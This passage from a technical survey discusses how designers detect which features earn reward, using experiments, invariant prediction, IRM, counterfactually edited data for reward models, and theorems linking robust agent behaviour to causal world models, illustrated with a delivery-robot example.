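*One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a narrower target, that length should not affect the reward when correctness is the same. The paper tests this on mathematics questions, where a correct solution can be short or long, by comparing a short correct answer, a long correct answer and an incorrect one. Some recent reward models penalised long answers, perhaps because earlier corrections had gone too far. This approach resembles the conditional penalty, but it holds fixed the quality that the designer cares about instead of the rater's choice. It therefore needs an independent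 way to measure that quality, which most open-ended questions lack.

Some developers avoid choosing a penalty by creating counterfactual texts and training on them directly, as in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025). In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) use about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention. Their reward model scored the same response higher when the prompt described a white or male person. To keep this bias out of the comparison, they adjust the demographic words in the two answers and score both under the same prompt. They still have to decide when invariance is appropriate, since a patient's sex can matter to a medical question. They therefore label whether the difference is relevant in each pair, and train for equal treatment only where it is not.

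## How many experiments or environments are enough?

A designer can penalise a model for using genre or length only after deciding that genre or length shouldn't matter. A designer who doesn't know which features matter has to find out by experiment or by comparing data from different conditions. The number of experiments needed can be three or several hundred, depending mostly on what the designer can rule out in advance.

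### How an experiment splits a class of graphs

The two chains and the fork in the table below imply the same independences, so passive data cannot separate them. *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery* (Eberhardt, 2012) shows how to tell them apart with a single experiment. When a variable is randomised, a random draw sets its value, which removes every arrow into it but leaves the arrows out of it.

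| True graph | After randomising Y | After randomising X |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | Y is related to Z only | X is related to Y and Z |
| X ← Y → Z | Y is related to X and Z | X is unrelated to both |
| X ← Y ← Z | Y is related to X only | X is unrelated to both |

Randomising Y gives a different result for each graph, but randomising X gives the same result for the fork and the second chain. Two graphs are *interventionally equivalent* for a set of experiments if they imply the same independences in every experiment in the set, as these two do when the set contains only experiments on X.

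*Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses a criterion that also covers *soft* interventions, which change how a variable responds to its causes without cutting it off from them. The criterion adds a marker variable for each experiment, with arrows into the variables the experiment altered. Two graphs are equivalent if, for every experiment, the extended graphs link the same pairs of variables and contain the same colliders. Even a soft change to X can show which way the arrow between X and Y points, because it alters Y only if X affects Y.

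### Counting experiments

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives the number of experiments needed to find the whole causal graph among N variables when nothing about it is known. If each experiment randomises one variable, N − 1 experiments are always enough for three or more variables, and in the worst case they are necessary, even if the researcher plans each one after seeing the earlier results. If an experiment can randomise any number of variables independently, the number falls to ⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1, which for 1,000 variables is 10 experiments instead of 999.

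Few experiments are needed because each one tests many pairs of variables at once. An experiment that randomises one variable of a pair shows whether that variable directly affects the other. An experiment that randomises neither shows whether the two are linked, and one that randomises both shows nothing about the link. An efficient way to cover every pair is to number the variables in binary and have experiment k randomise those with a 1 in position k. Any two numbers differ in some position, so with eight variables, numbered 000 to 111, at least one of three experiments randomises exactly one member of any given pair. But variable 111 is randomised every time, so these experiments cannot distinguish an arrow into it from no link at all. A fourth study that randomises nothing can distinguish the two. With seven variables, the number 111 can be left unused, and three experiments are enough.

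Practical limits on how many variables an experiment can change at once raise the number of experiments needed. For 64 variables, seven experiments are enough without a limit, but it can take 31 experiments if each can randomise at most four.

These counts assume no hidden common causes, selection or feedback. They also assume that each experiment reveals every independence exactly, which requires unlimited data and faithfulness. With hidden variables, Eberhardt and colleagues only conjecture that N single-variable experiments, or 2 log₂ N larger ones, would be enough.

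Prior knowledge reduces the number of experiments needed. There are 29,281 possible causal graphs on five variables, but in one of Eberhardt's examples passive data rule out all but 12, and two well-chosen experiments are always enough to identify the right one. Eberhardt conjectures that the number of experiments needed after passive observation is log₂ c, rounded up, where c is the size of the largest group of variables in which every pair is linked.

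### Finding one rewarded feature among eight

A designer can find out what earns a reward without knowing the whole causal graph. Suppose the same eight objects sit together on every doorstep along the delivery robot's route. A parcel earns a reward of 1 if it lies beside one particular object and 0 otherwise, with no errors. In each test, an experimenter moves four of the objects to the garden gate, and the robot leaves a parcel there.

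| Object that earns the reward | Test 1: mat, lamp, plant, bell at gate | Test 2: mat, lamp, bench, boot rack at gate | Test 3: mat, plant, bench, crate at gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Plant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bell | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bench | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Boot rack | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Crate | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Umbrella stand | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the eight objects has its own pattern of yes-or-no results, so three deliveries are enough to identify the right one. Two would not be enough, because two results can form only four patterns. Twenty such tests could distinguish a million candidates. An observer could use the same arrangements to learn which object a trained robot heads for, provided the robot pursues exactly one of the eight.

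The list of candidates has to be complete. If the reward might belong to the doorstep itself, the doorstep is a ninth candidate. It gives the same three zeros as the umbrella stand, so a fourth test is needed to tell them apart. Noise also increases the number of deliveries needed. If each reward is wrong 10% of the time, three deliveries identify the object with probability 73%. Repeating each test five times and taking the majority result raises this to 97%, but requires 15 deliveries.

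The design fails more seriously if the reward depends on two features together. Suppose a parcel earns the reward only when it lies beside both the lamp and the plant. Both are at the gate only in test 1, so the results are 1, 0, 0. The table would then identify the bell as the rewarded feature, although the bell has no effect on the reward. Another delivery beside the bell alone would expose the mistake.

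Eight objects form 28 pairs, so finding the right pair takes at least five tests. Six are always enough if the experimenter knows that exactly two objects matter jointly and can choose each test after seeing the result of the last. The experimenter puts the objects in a fixed order and looks for the shortest run, starting from the first object, that earns the reward at the gate. The last object in that run is one of the pair. The experimenter can find it in three tests by halving the possibilities each time, then find its partner among the objects before it in at most three more.

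If any combination of the eight objects might matter, there are 256 possible arrangements at the gate. The training records cover only two, all eight objects together and none at all, so 254 deliveries remain to be tested. So many remain because the experimenter now knows much less about how the objects combine.

Eberhardt and colleagues use "experiment" to mean a study with unlimited data, so none of these tests, each a single delivery, counts as one. Repeatedly scattering all eight objects independently at random would be one experiment in their sense, and it would eventually show the reward for all 256 arrangements.

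### Environments as unlabelled experiments

Designers often have data from several towns, seasons or groups of users without knowing exactly how these differ. Each of these *environments* resembles an experiment whose target nobody wrote down. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use such data to search for the causes of a variable Y. They assume that in every environment e,

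Yᵉ = μ + Xᵉγ + εᵉ,

where the coefficients γ are nonzero only for a set of variables S\*. The noise ε is independent of the variables in S\* and has the same distribution everywhere. In a linear causal model, the direct causes of Y form such a set if the environments differ only through interventions on variables other than Y and no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes.

*Invariant causal prediction* tests every subset S of the candidate causes. It rejects S if the best prediction of Y from S has different coefficients in different environments, or errors that are distributed differently. The estimate Ŝ contains only the variables that belong to every surviving subset. If each test wrongly rejects a valid subset with probability at most α, then

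P(Ŝ ⊆ S\*) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds because S\* passes its own test with probability at least 1 − α, and when it does, any variable found in every subset that passes must belong to S\*. This is true for any number of environments and doesn't require faithfulness. But the guarantee limits only false inclusions, so Ŝ may omit real causes or be empty.

This can happen with the robot's records. In two districts the mat is always at the door, but the robot reaches the door in 90% of deliveries in one and 80% in the other. Average reward therefore differs, which rules out the empty subset. Knowing whether the parcel is at the door predicts the reward equally well in both districts, and so does knowing whether it is on the mat. The subsets {door} and {mat} both remain, and since they have no member in common, the estimate is empty. In a third district, some mats lie elsewhere. Being on the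 mat predicts the reward less well there, so the analyst can reject {mat} without knowing which mats moved or why. The remaining subsets, {door} and {door, mat}, have only the door in common, so the estimate is {door}.

The estimate is also empty if there is only one environment, or if Y has the same distribution in all of them. Peters and colleagues give an example in which Y keeps the same distribution despite two experiments. Two causes of Y normally offset each other, and fixing either one at zero happens to leave the distribution of Y unchanged.

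The number of environments matters less than what varies between them. Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear models with Gaussian noise, the data identify every direct cause of Y if, for each variable other than Y, some environment changes that variable alone. Two environments can also be enough if the second disturbs all the candidate causes at once by independent random amounts. If every district has its mats at the door, a thousand districts are no better than two for separating the effect of the mat from that of the door.

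A designer with a single dataset can create environments by splitting it, but only by a variable that Y doesn't influence. For example, the designer can split deliveries by date if the date comes before the reward, but not by whether the customer later complained, because the complaint may depend on the reward.

Sometimes it is enough to know which mechanisms changed. In *PRIM*, Lohse, Dhir and colleagues (2026) prove that data from the normal and faulty operation of a complex system can identify the variables whose mechanisms changed, even when the data cannot identify the causal graph. The theorem assumes that there are no hidden common causes, that the effects of the fault don't cancel out, and that someone has already noticed at least one abnormal variable.

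### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing every subset is impractical with many variables, and it makes little sense for images, where individual pixels are not meaningful causes. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) instead trains a network to find the stable features. In the paper's opening example, 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% in another. Green predicts "cow" in both countries, but not equally strongly, so the best rule based on the background differs between them.

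Let Φ be the features that the network computes, w the classifier applied to them, and Rᵉ the average error in environment e. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) chooses Φ and w to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w being the best classifier on Φ in every environment.

This problem is hard to solve directly, so the practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the prediction itself and minimises

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

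The penalty is zero when no slight rescaling of all the outputs would reduce the error in any environment.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits. Each image is labelled by whether its digit is 5 or higher, but 25% of the labels are wrong. Colour does not match the label in 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test. A rule based on colour is therefore about 85% accurate in training, while the best rule based on the digit is 75% accurate. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. IRMv1 reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, close to the 73.0% test accuracy of a network given the images without colour.

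Two training environments were enough here, but the accompanying theorem requires far more, and the number grows with the number of input dimensions. The theorem covers only linear models, and Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar result for nonlinear networks.

### When stable features are not causal

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that invariant risk minimization (IRM) can fail when there are too few training environments. In the paper's model, some features have the same relationship to the label in every environment, while dₑ others have a relationship that varies. If the inputs are a linear mixture of these features and there are more than dₑ training environments, solving the IRM problem exactly gives the best predictor that uses only the stable features. With dₑ environments or fewer, the solution relies on unstable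 features, even with unlimited data.

For example, suppose two unstable features average 3 and 1 for positive examples in the first environment, and 1 and 3 in the second. The signs are reversed for negative examples, and the noise is equal throughout. The sum of the features averages 4 for positive examples in both environments, so it looks stable. In a later environment where both features average −2 for positive examples, the sum predicts the wrong label. A third training environment where both average 3 would have exposed the problem, because no informative combination of the two features behaves identically in all three.

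Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a nonlinear network can nearly minimise the penalised objective and almost always agree with the ideal predictor in training, but behave like an ordinary model on nearly every input in environments sufficiently unlike those in training. If the unstable correlations are reversed in those environments, its accuracy is close to zero. A flexible network can behave this way by using the stable features only for inputs that resemble the training data. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. The experiment with coloured digits suggests that training sometimes doesn't.

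IRMv1 can also fail because its penalty checks only whether rescaling the outputs would reduce the error. Suppose labels are +1 or −1, and a digit signal agrees with the label 90% of the time everywhere. A colour signal agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other. The best rule that ignores colour outputs 0.8 times the digit signal and has an average squared error of 0.36. Another rule outputs about 0.96 times the digit signal when the two signals agree and 0.29 times when they disagree. Rescaling improves neither rule in either environment, so both have zero penalty. The second rule scores better under IRMv1 because its errors are lower, at 0.30 and 0.33. But if colour later agrees with the label only 10% of the time, this rule's error rises to 0.76, compared with 0.61 for ordinary training on the pooled data and 0.36 for the rule that ignores colour.

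*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports failures of IRMv1 on variants of the coloured digits. The failures were clearest when colour was the stable feature and the digit was the unstable one, the reverse of the original test.

### Environments for an agent that acts

Arjovsky and colleagues suggest treating reinforcement learning episodes as environments, so that an agent learns the parts of its behaviour that reliably lead to reward. A natural setting for this is a *block Markov decision process*, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent sees rich observations, such as camera images, each of which comes from exactly one state. Environments share states and dynamics but differ in appearance, for example in the wallpaper.

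Invariant prediction then has to be applied repeatedly, first to find the variables that directly affect the reward, then to find variables at the previous step that affect those, and so on until it finds no new ones. For the delivery robot, the search might lead from the parcel's position to the robot's grip and then to its battery charge, but not to the wallpaper. If there are k relevant variables and each search has error rate α, the chance of including any irrelevant variable is at most kα, which is 10% for ten relevant variables and α = 0.01.

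Omitting a variable matters more for an agent than in a scientific study, where an empty set only means that the analyst has learned nothing. An agent still has to act, and if it ignores its battery because the charge never varied in training, it could run out of power halfway down the street. When the inputs are images, the agent also has to learn the variables, which raises the same difficulties as IRM.

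A designer with a simulator doesn't have to use a fixed set of environments. Minimax-regret training lets an adversary choose them, but the guarantee that Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove for it assumes that the adversary can always find the environments where regret is greatest.

One adversarial method for choosing training levels stores those with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. In a maze where the cheese is usually in the corner, this method produced agents that sought the cheese even when only 1% of the levels put it elsewhere. Ordinary training needed far more of these levels. But the method can't replay a level it has never generated, so it failed when such levels became too rare. A second method also edits stored levels. When its edits could move the cheese out of the corner, it worked even if the cheese was in the corner in every original level.

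The adversary also has to estimate regret, usually by comparing the agent's current score with the highest score it has achieved on that level. In the maze with keys and chests, agents seldom achieved a high score by chance when chests were scarce, so the estimate missed the levels that distinguished the proxy from the intended goal. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training. When given the exact best score for each level, it succeeded in all three mazes, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals.

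### Combining experiments with existing records

Experiments usually cost more than passive data, so a designer may want to know how informative each is. *The relative value of interventional and observational samples in Bayesian Causal Linear Gaussian Models* (Lungu, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) compares them for two variables with a linear relationship and Gaussian noise. The analysis starts with equal probabilities for three possibilities: A causes B, B causes A, or the two are unrelated. If one variable does cause the other, passive data eventually rule out "unrelated" but never settle the direction. The final probabilities of the two directions depend on prior assumptions about the strength of the effect and the noise, and in one simulation the wrong direction came out as more probable.

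Adding experiments that fix B at a chosen value changes this. With N samples in total, a proportion η of them passive, the remaining doubt shrinks roughly as

e^(−N·D(η)),

where D depends on the mixture. In one example in which B really is the cause, D is 0.53 when 10% of the samples are passive, 0.30 at 50% and 0.07 at 90%. Ignoring constant factors, 20 samples would leave a doubt of about 0.003%, 0.2% and 25% respectively.

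Combining passive data with experiments is sometimes better than using experiments alone. If A causes B, fixing B makes the two independent, just as they would be if they were unrelated. Passive data are then needed to show that they are connected, and experiments to show the direction, so the best mixture always contains both. If B causes A, some passive data can still help when the effect is moderately strong and the experiment moves B by less than its natural variation. In the cases that Lungu and colleagues plot, adding passive samples to a fixed number of experimental ones helps identify a real effect faster. If the variables are unrelated, uncertainty falls only in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, with or without experiments, so reducing it tenfold takes about 100 times as many samples.

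## Can recorded or edited data replace live experiments?

Live experiments are slow and sometimes dangerous, so developers train large models mostly on fixed datasets of text, video and human ratings. Kirk and Krueger argued in 2022 that a model trained this way may rely on unreliable correlations however large it becomes. Later experiments support part of their argument, but also show that a model can learn a good deal about causes from a fixed dataset if it contains other people's experiments.

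### The case against relying on scale

Kirk and Krueger consider models that learn to minimise their average prediction error on a fixed dataset. In their example, people wear shorts and buy ice cream when the sun shines, but the dataset omits the weather. Someone in shorts buys ice cream with probability 90% on a sunny day and 25% otherwise. If the sun shines on 80% of the occasions when people wear shorts in one town, and on 20% in another, the correct prediction for someone in shorts is 77% in the first town and 38% in the second. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both, with no record of the town, predicts 57.5% for both. More data from either town would change this prediction but not make it correct for both towns.

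The greater harm comes when somebody uses a predictor to choose actions. An ice cream seller who relied on the correlation might hand out free shorts, which would not make anyone want ice cream and might reduce demand by keeping customers cool. Developers train models on recordings but then let them act, and a model's actions can create situations that the recordings never covered. The model may then become incompetent, or competently pursue the wrong goal.

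Kirk and Krueger doubt that the obvious remedies would work. Developers can't collect recordings that match every future situation, least of all for tasks that people have never done. Methods based on invariance require knowing which environment each example came from. Continuous training during deployment could come too late if an early mistake is catastrophic. They think the biggest uncertainty is whether fine-tuning (a shorter round of extra training, for example on human feedback) can correct the spurious correlations a large model has already learned.

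The two errors in the ice cream example need different remedies. Recording the town would fix the predictions, but the seller would still hand out shorts, because people within each town dress for the weather. To avoid that mistake, the model needs a record of the weather, or of days when somebody handed out shorts at random.

### Objections and replies

The main objection in the discussion under the post was that training text is full of causal knowledge. People write that the moon causes tides and explain why correlation isn't causation, and a model has to learn some of this to predict such text well. One commenter added that people also learn most of their science from books. The person who replied conceded that models would learn to imitate human talk about causes, which takes some causal reasoning, but questioned whether the models would apply that knowledge robustly or use it in their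 own internal reasoning.

Another commenter argued that a network could infer the missing cause. If shorts, sunscreen and ice cream rise and fall together, something like sunshine probably causes all three, and Mendel inferred hereditary factors without observing them. The reply was that a model can propose hidden causes but can't determine which is right without labels or interventions, and that Mendel had needed interventions too.

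Others expected large models to find the true causes because a causal model explains the data more compactly than a long list of coincidences. A preference for compact explanations may help when the data already contain cases that contradict the coincidences. But it gives no reason to prefer the delivery robot's door rule to its mat rule, since both are short and fit every record.

Another suggestion was that a confused model would fail early in fine-tuning and then unlearn its confusion. Kirk and Krueger replied that more training with the same objective might only teach the model the correlations in the new data. They thought training on the consequences of the model's own actions would work better, but left open whether it would be enough.

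### Does scale help in practice?

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, tested the effect of scale on the brake-lamp problem. Their small networks saw whether an obstacle was ahead, whether the lamp was lit from the previous step, and three irrelevant random numbers. The networks learned only from a perfect driver's actions, and the researchers scored each one by

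c = log P(brake | obstacle, lamp off) − log P(brake | no obstacle, lamp on).

A driver who responds only to obstacles has an infinite score. Every nonlinear network came close to the correct rule, and deeper ones learned it faster. A purely linear network made no progress, although a linear rule would have been enough. Training could succeed because the recordings included the rare moments when the lamp did not match the presence of an obstacle.

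The researchers then trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on up to about 7,000 hours of recordings of people playing video games. To measure how far a model relied on the screen rather than on the player's past actions, they replaced about half of the images with images from other scenes in the same game and recorded how much its predictions changed. This score generally rose with model size and with the amount of data, except on the smallest dataset, which had 30 million frames. But the score doesn't measure whether a model uses the right part of the screen. The full dataset was also not entirely passive, since it included some human corrections of an agent's own play, which made up less than 1% of the data.

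Scale therefore seems to help when the deciding cases are in the recordings but rare. It helps less when the expert reacts to something the recordings omit. In Tagor and colleagues' windy mazes, for example, imitators that used every sensor failed once the wind changed.

### Learning to experiment from recordings

A model may not need to learn every causal fact from its training data if it can learn how to discover them by experiment. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple argument that recordings can teach this. Suppose an expert meets many unfamiliar systems. In each one, the expert first sets every variable in turn and watches what changes, then uses the results to reach a goal. An imitator can easily copy the experiments, because their sequence is nearly the same every time. Once the imitator has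 run them on a new system, it has all the information the expert would have had.

They tested this with systems of five variables, A to E, whose causal links and strengths changed in every episode. The agent had five steps to experiment and was then told which variable to maximize. It learned only by cloning an expert's behavior. In all 1,277 causal structures used for training, D had no influence on E, even indirectly, though the two could be correlated. In the test, D was the strongest influence on E.

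The agent still earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's much more closely than those of simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or acting on the variable most correlated with the goal. In a version with ten variables, where a cue marked five as relevant, the agent also learned to experiment on exactly those five, including in combinations it had never seen.

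When the researchers replaced the experimenting phase with one in which the agent could only watch, its performance fell sharply, even on the kinds of system it had trained on. Performance also depended on the variety of recorded experiments. The agent generalised less well with 428 training structures than with 1,277, and it did poorly with 195.

These results are compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem because the recordings contained interventions and their outcomes. Lampinen and colleagues note that the data in a scientific paper do not become observational when someone reads the paper instead of writing it. The agents also avoided self-delusion because the expert's actions carried no private information about a new system. The agents could discover everything the expert knew about it by running the same experiments.

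Recordings can also separate candidate goals if they include explanations. In another task, the rewarded object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so the demonstrations fitted three goals equally well. During training, the agents learned to predict a written explanation that mentioned only one of these features. When the researchers later offered objects that were each unusual in a different feature, agents trained on explanations about shape tended to choose the object with the unusual shape, and those trained on explanations about texture tended to choose the one with the unusual texture. The explanations probably worked because their wording changed with the object, which forced the network to represent the feature they described. They determined the agents' goal even though no training example separated the three features, but explanations that named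 the wrong feature would have taught the wrong goal just as firmly.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only by predicting text. Its prompt contained four example games in which a player changed one feature of an object at a time to find which feature earned the reward. The answer in the examples was always one of two features, but the model could solve new games in which the answer was the third, only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The model also did far worse on games about texture when the examples left out failed tests of texture. These tests were missing when the example player tried colour, then shape, then texture, and stopped on finding the answer, because games about colour and shape ended before the player reached texture.

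More recent language models still have difficulty when a game hides its mechanism. *CausalGame* (2026) tests them in survival games with hidden common causes, selection and measurement error. The best achievable survival rate is about 82%. GPT-5.5 reached 66.8%, and with more computation for reasoning it reached 67.8% at one setting and 65.4% at the highest. The very few runs that reached the optimum scored zero for causal reasoning, which suggests they succeeded by trial and error. The tests date from July 2026, so newer models may do better. They also don't isolate the effect of passive training, because developers usually fine-tune such models interactively.

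### Editing the missing cases into the data

If recorded data lacks the deciding cases, people can sometimes write them. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid workers to rewrite favourable film reviews as unfavourable ones and vice versa, changing no more than necessary. One worker changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars". The word "horror" was more common in the original unfavourable reviews, but workers left it because it doesn't express an opinion. It therefore appears with both labels in the combined data and no longer predicts either.

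The table compares equal amounts of training data for a linear model based on word frequencies and for BERT.

| Accuracy (%) | Linear model, original reviews | Linear model, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 original reviews | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 original, 1,700 revised | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

A test on edited reviews favours models trained on edited reviews. Text from other sources is a fairer test, and BERT also did better there with the edited data, scoring 85.1% instead of 80.0% on Amazon reviews and 82.9% instead of 79.3% on Twitter.

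The method was less successful on sentence pairs, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT scored 73.5% on ordinary pairs after training on a mixture of original and edited pairs, but 77.8% after training on the same number of original pairs alone. In 2020, William Huang, Haokun Liu and Samuel Bowman found that models trained with added edited pairs generalised no better than models trained on ordinary data. Nitish Joshi and He He later attributed such failures to edits that cover too few of the features that matter.

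Narrow edits can do harm because they teach a model to ignore real evidence that the editors left unchanged, just as they teach it to ignore "horror". Suppose an editor changes "dull" to "gripping" but overlooks "I checked my watch twice". That remark now appears with both labels, so the model learns to ignore it. Kaushik and colleagues found that the unedited parts of reviews still carried some information. Three of their five models, trained with the edited words removed, were 58% to 60% accurate on complete reviews. Some of that information may be coincidental and some genuine, and the edits teach a model to ignore both.

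One response is to make larger edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely, and in some settings their data improved sentiment models more than the hand-edited reviews did. But a freer rewrite may also change features that should stay fixed, so that the original and the rewrite no longer differ in only one way.

### Edited answers for reward models

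*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* applies the idea to human preferences over text with a method called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that should matter in an answer, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

An improved answer may also be longer, so these pairs alone could teach the reward model to favour length. Crome therefore attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. If Δ is the difference between the two rewards and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), the training penalty for a tie is

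−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is smallest when the rewards are equal. A long answer about tides and a short one are equally useless to someone asking for a soup recipe, so length should earn nothing. Nobody has to name length as a suspect in advance.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, for reward models built on two open language models. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons.

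| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, difficult chat | 52.9 | 64.8 | 61.7 |

On a second benchmark, which paraphrases the text or adds irrelevant material, the Gemma version of Crome did better on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But its accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to RewardBench, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Most of its lead on altered text therefore comes from higher accuracy overall, and only a small part from greater resistance to the alterations. The tied pairs helped, since every version that included some kind of tie did better than one with only the improved and worsened answers.

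According to an accompanying theorem, the error in the learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features when the edits are ideal. The theorem assumes that each edit flips exactly one relevant quality and that relevant qualities never affect irrelevant features. Length violates the second assumption whenever a clearer answer has to be longer, which is why the tied pairs matter in practice.

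### What the record has to include

Crome's edited pairs resemble experiments, but their labels come from the instruction to improve or worsen an answer, not from a new human judgement. If the language model wrongly treated a confident tone as something people value, it would write confident versions and label them as better. Thousands of examples could repeat this mistake, and the reward model would learn it. Testing the assumption would require showing people the edited answers and recording their choices.

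Even recorded outcomes can mislead if the record omits how the cases arose. On the confounded delivery round, where generous householders owned more of the mats, approval was 82% with a mat and 58% without, although nobody cared about mats. Suppose that on another round people do care about mats, and a courier who places them by coin toss records the same two figures. If the logs list only mats and approvals, adding more entries would never show on which round householders care about mats. A note of how the mats got to each door would show that only the coin-toss log measures the effect of mats.

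## Does robust behaviour show that an agent has learned the causal structure?

Even if incomplete records leave a learner unable to tell what its designers want, an observer can experiment on the finished system by changing its surroundings and watching how it responds. Several theorems show how much those responses reveal about the system's beliefs. They prove that if an agent keeps doing well as conditions change, its choices determine a model of its environment.

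### Causal influence diagrams

A *causal influence diagram* is a causal graph with three kinds of variable: *chance* variables, which describe the environment; *decision* variables, which the agent sets; and *utility* variables, which are the scores the agent receives. Arrows into a decision come from whatever the agent can observe when it chooses, and arrows into a utility come from whatever affects the score. The diagram includes a probability rule for each chance variable and a formula for each utility. It has no rule for the decision because the agent's policy supplies one.

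For the delivery robot, the chance variables are the positions of the door and the mat. The decision is where to leave the parcel, and the utility is 1 at the door and 0 elsewhere. Arrows run from the door to the mat, and from both the door and the decision to the utility. If the robot's camera can see only the mat, another arrow runs from the mat to the decision. The mat then affects the utility only through the robot's choice, but the robot still has to know how the mat's position depends on the door's.

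### The robust-agents theorem

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that faces many *local interventions*. Each one replaces a variable's value with a chosen function of that value, for example by fixing it, shifting it or turning every "yes" into a "no". The experimenter may also hide some of the agent's observations, which is called masking, or pick among interventions at random with known probabilities. The agent learns which intervention or mixture σ is in force and responds with a policy π_σ. If π\*_σ is the best policy under σ, the agent's regret must satisfy

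E[U | π\*_σ] − E[U | π_σ] ≤ δ for every σ.

Richens and Everitt prove that these policies determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility. Each conditional probability in the model is within γ(δ) of its true value, where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. If regret is zero, the policies determine the graph and all its probabilities exactly; otherwise, the recovered graph may lack the weakest arrows. They also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

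The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The observer knows the utility function.
- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that feed into the utility. This holds for most diagnosis and classification, but not for most robotics.
- No single policy is best for every possible environment. If one were, the agent could use it without knowing anything about its surroundings.
- The diagram includes every common cause, although the agent need not observe them all.

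The theorem assumes that the agent is told about the intervention, but it also applies to an agent that can cope without being told, because that agent can ignore the information. Without being told, working out what has changed can be hard or impossible. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, give the example of a fair coin that starts to land heads 75% of the time. Someone may be turning half the tails into heads, or turning all the tails into heads and half the original heads into tails.

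The theorem covers almost all diagrams, meaning that the exceptions have measure zero, as in the causal hierarchy theorem. One exception is a diagram with a variable that changes the spread of the score but not its average. An agent that maximises its average score would make the same choices regardless of that variable, so its choices cannot reveal the variable's influence.

### Reading beliefs from a switching point

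Levine illustrates the proof with an agent that chooses between two treatments for a patient who may have a hidden condition. Suppose drug A cures an unknown share p of patients with the condition and nobody without it. Drug B cures 30% of patients whether or not they have the condition. The agent scores 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise.

An experimenter sets the hidden condition to 1 (present) with probability α, tells the agent the value of α, and records which drug it picks. The expected score is αp for drug A and 0.3 for drug B, so an optimal agent switches drugs when αp = 0.3. If it switches from B to A at α = 0.5, its choices imply a cure rate of p = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. A switch at α = 0.4 would imply p = 0.75.

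Suppose drug A might also cure some patients who don't have the condition. Let p₁ be its cure rate among patients with the condition and p₀ its cure rate among those without it. A single switching point gives only one equation, αp₁ + (1 − α)p₀ = 0.3, for these two unknowns. Richens and Everitt solve this problem by mixing each intervention with another whose payoff the observer already knows. Let R be 1 if drug A would cure the patient and 0 if it would not. In each row of the table, the experimenter performs the first intervention with probability q and the second otherwise.

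| With probability q | Otherwise | Agent switches drugs at | Equation | Implied belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the condition to 1 | Set R to 0 | q = 0.50 | q·p₁ = 0.3 | p₁ = 0.6 |
| Set the condition to 0 | Set R to 1 | q = 0.78 | q·p₀ + (1 − q) = 0.3 | p₀ = 0.1 |
| Change nothing | Set R to 0 | q = 0.60 | q·P(R = 1) = 0.3 | P(R = 1) = 0.5 |

Since p₁ and p₀ differ, the agent's choices imply an arrow from the condition to R. The last row also shows how common the agent believes the condition is. If a share h of patients have it, then 0.6h + 0.1(1 − h) = 0.5, so h = 0.8. The general proof works backwards in the same way, from the utility to its direct causes and then to their causes.

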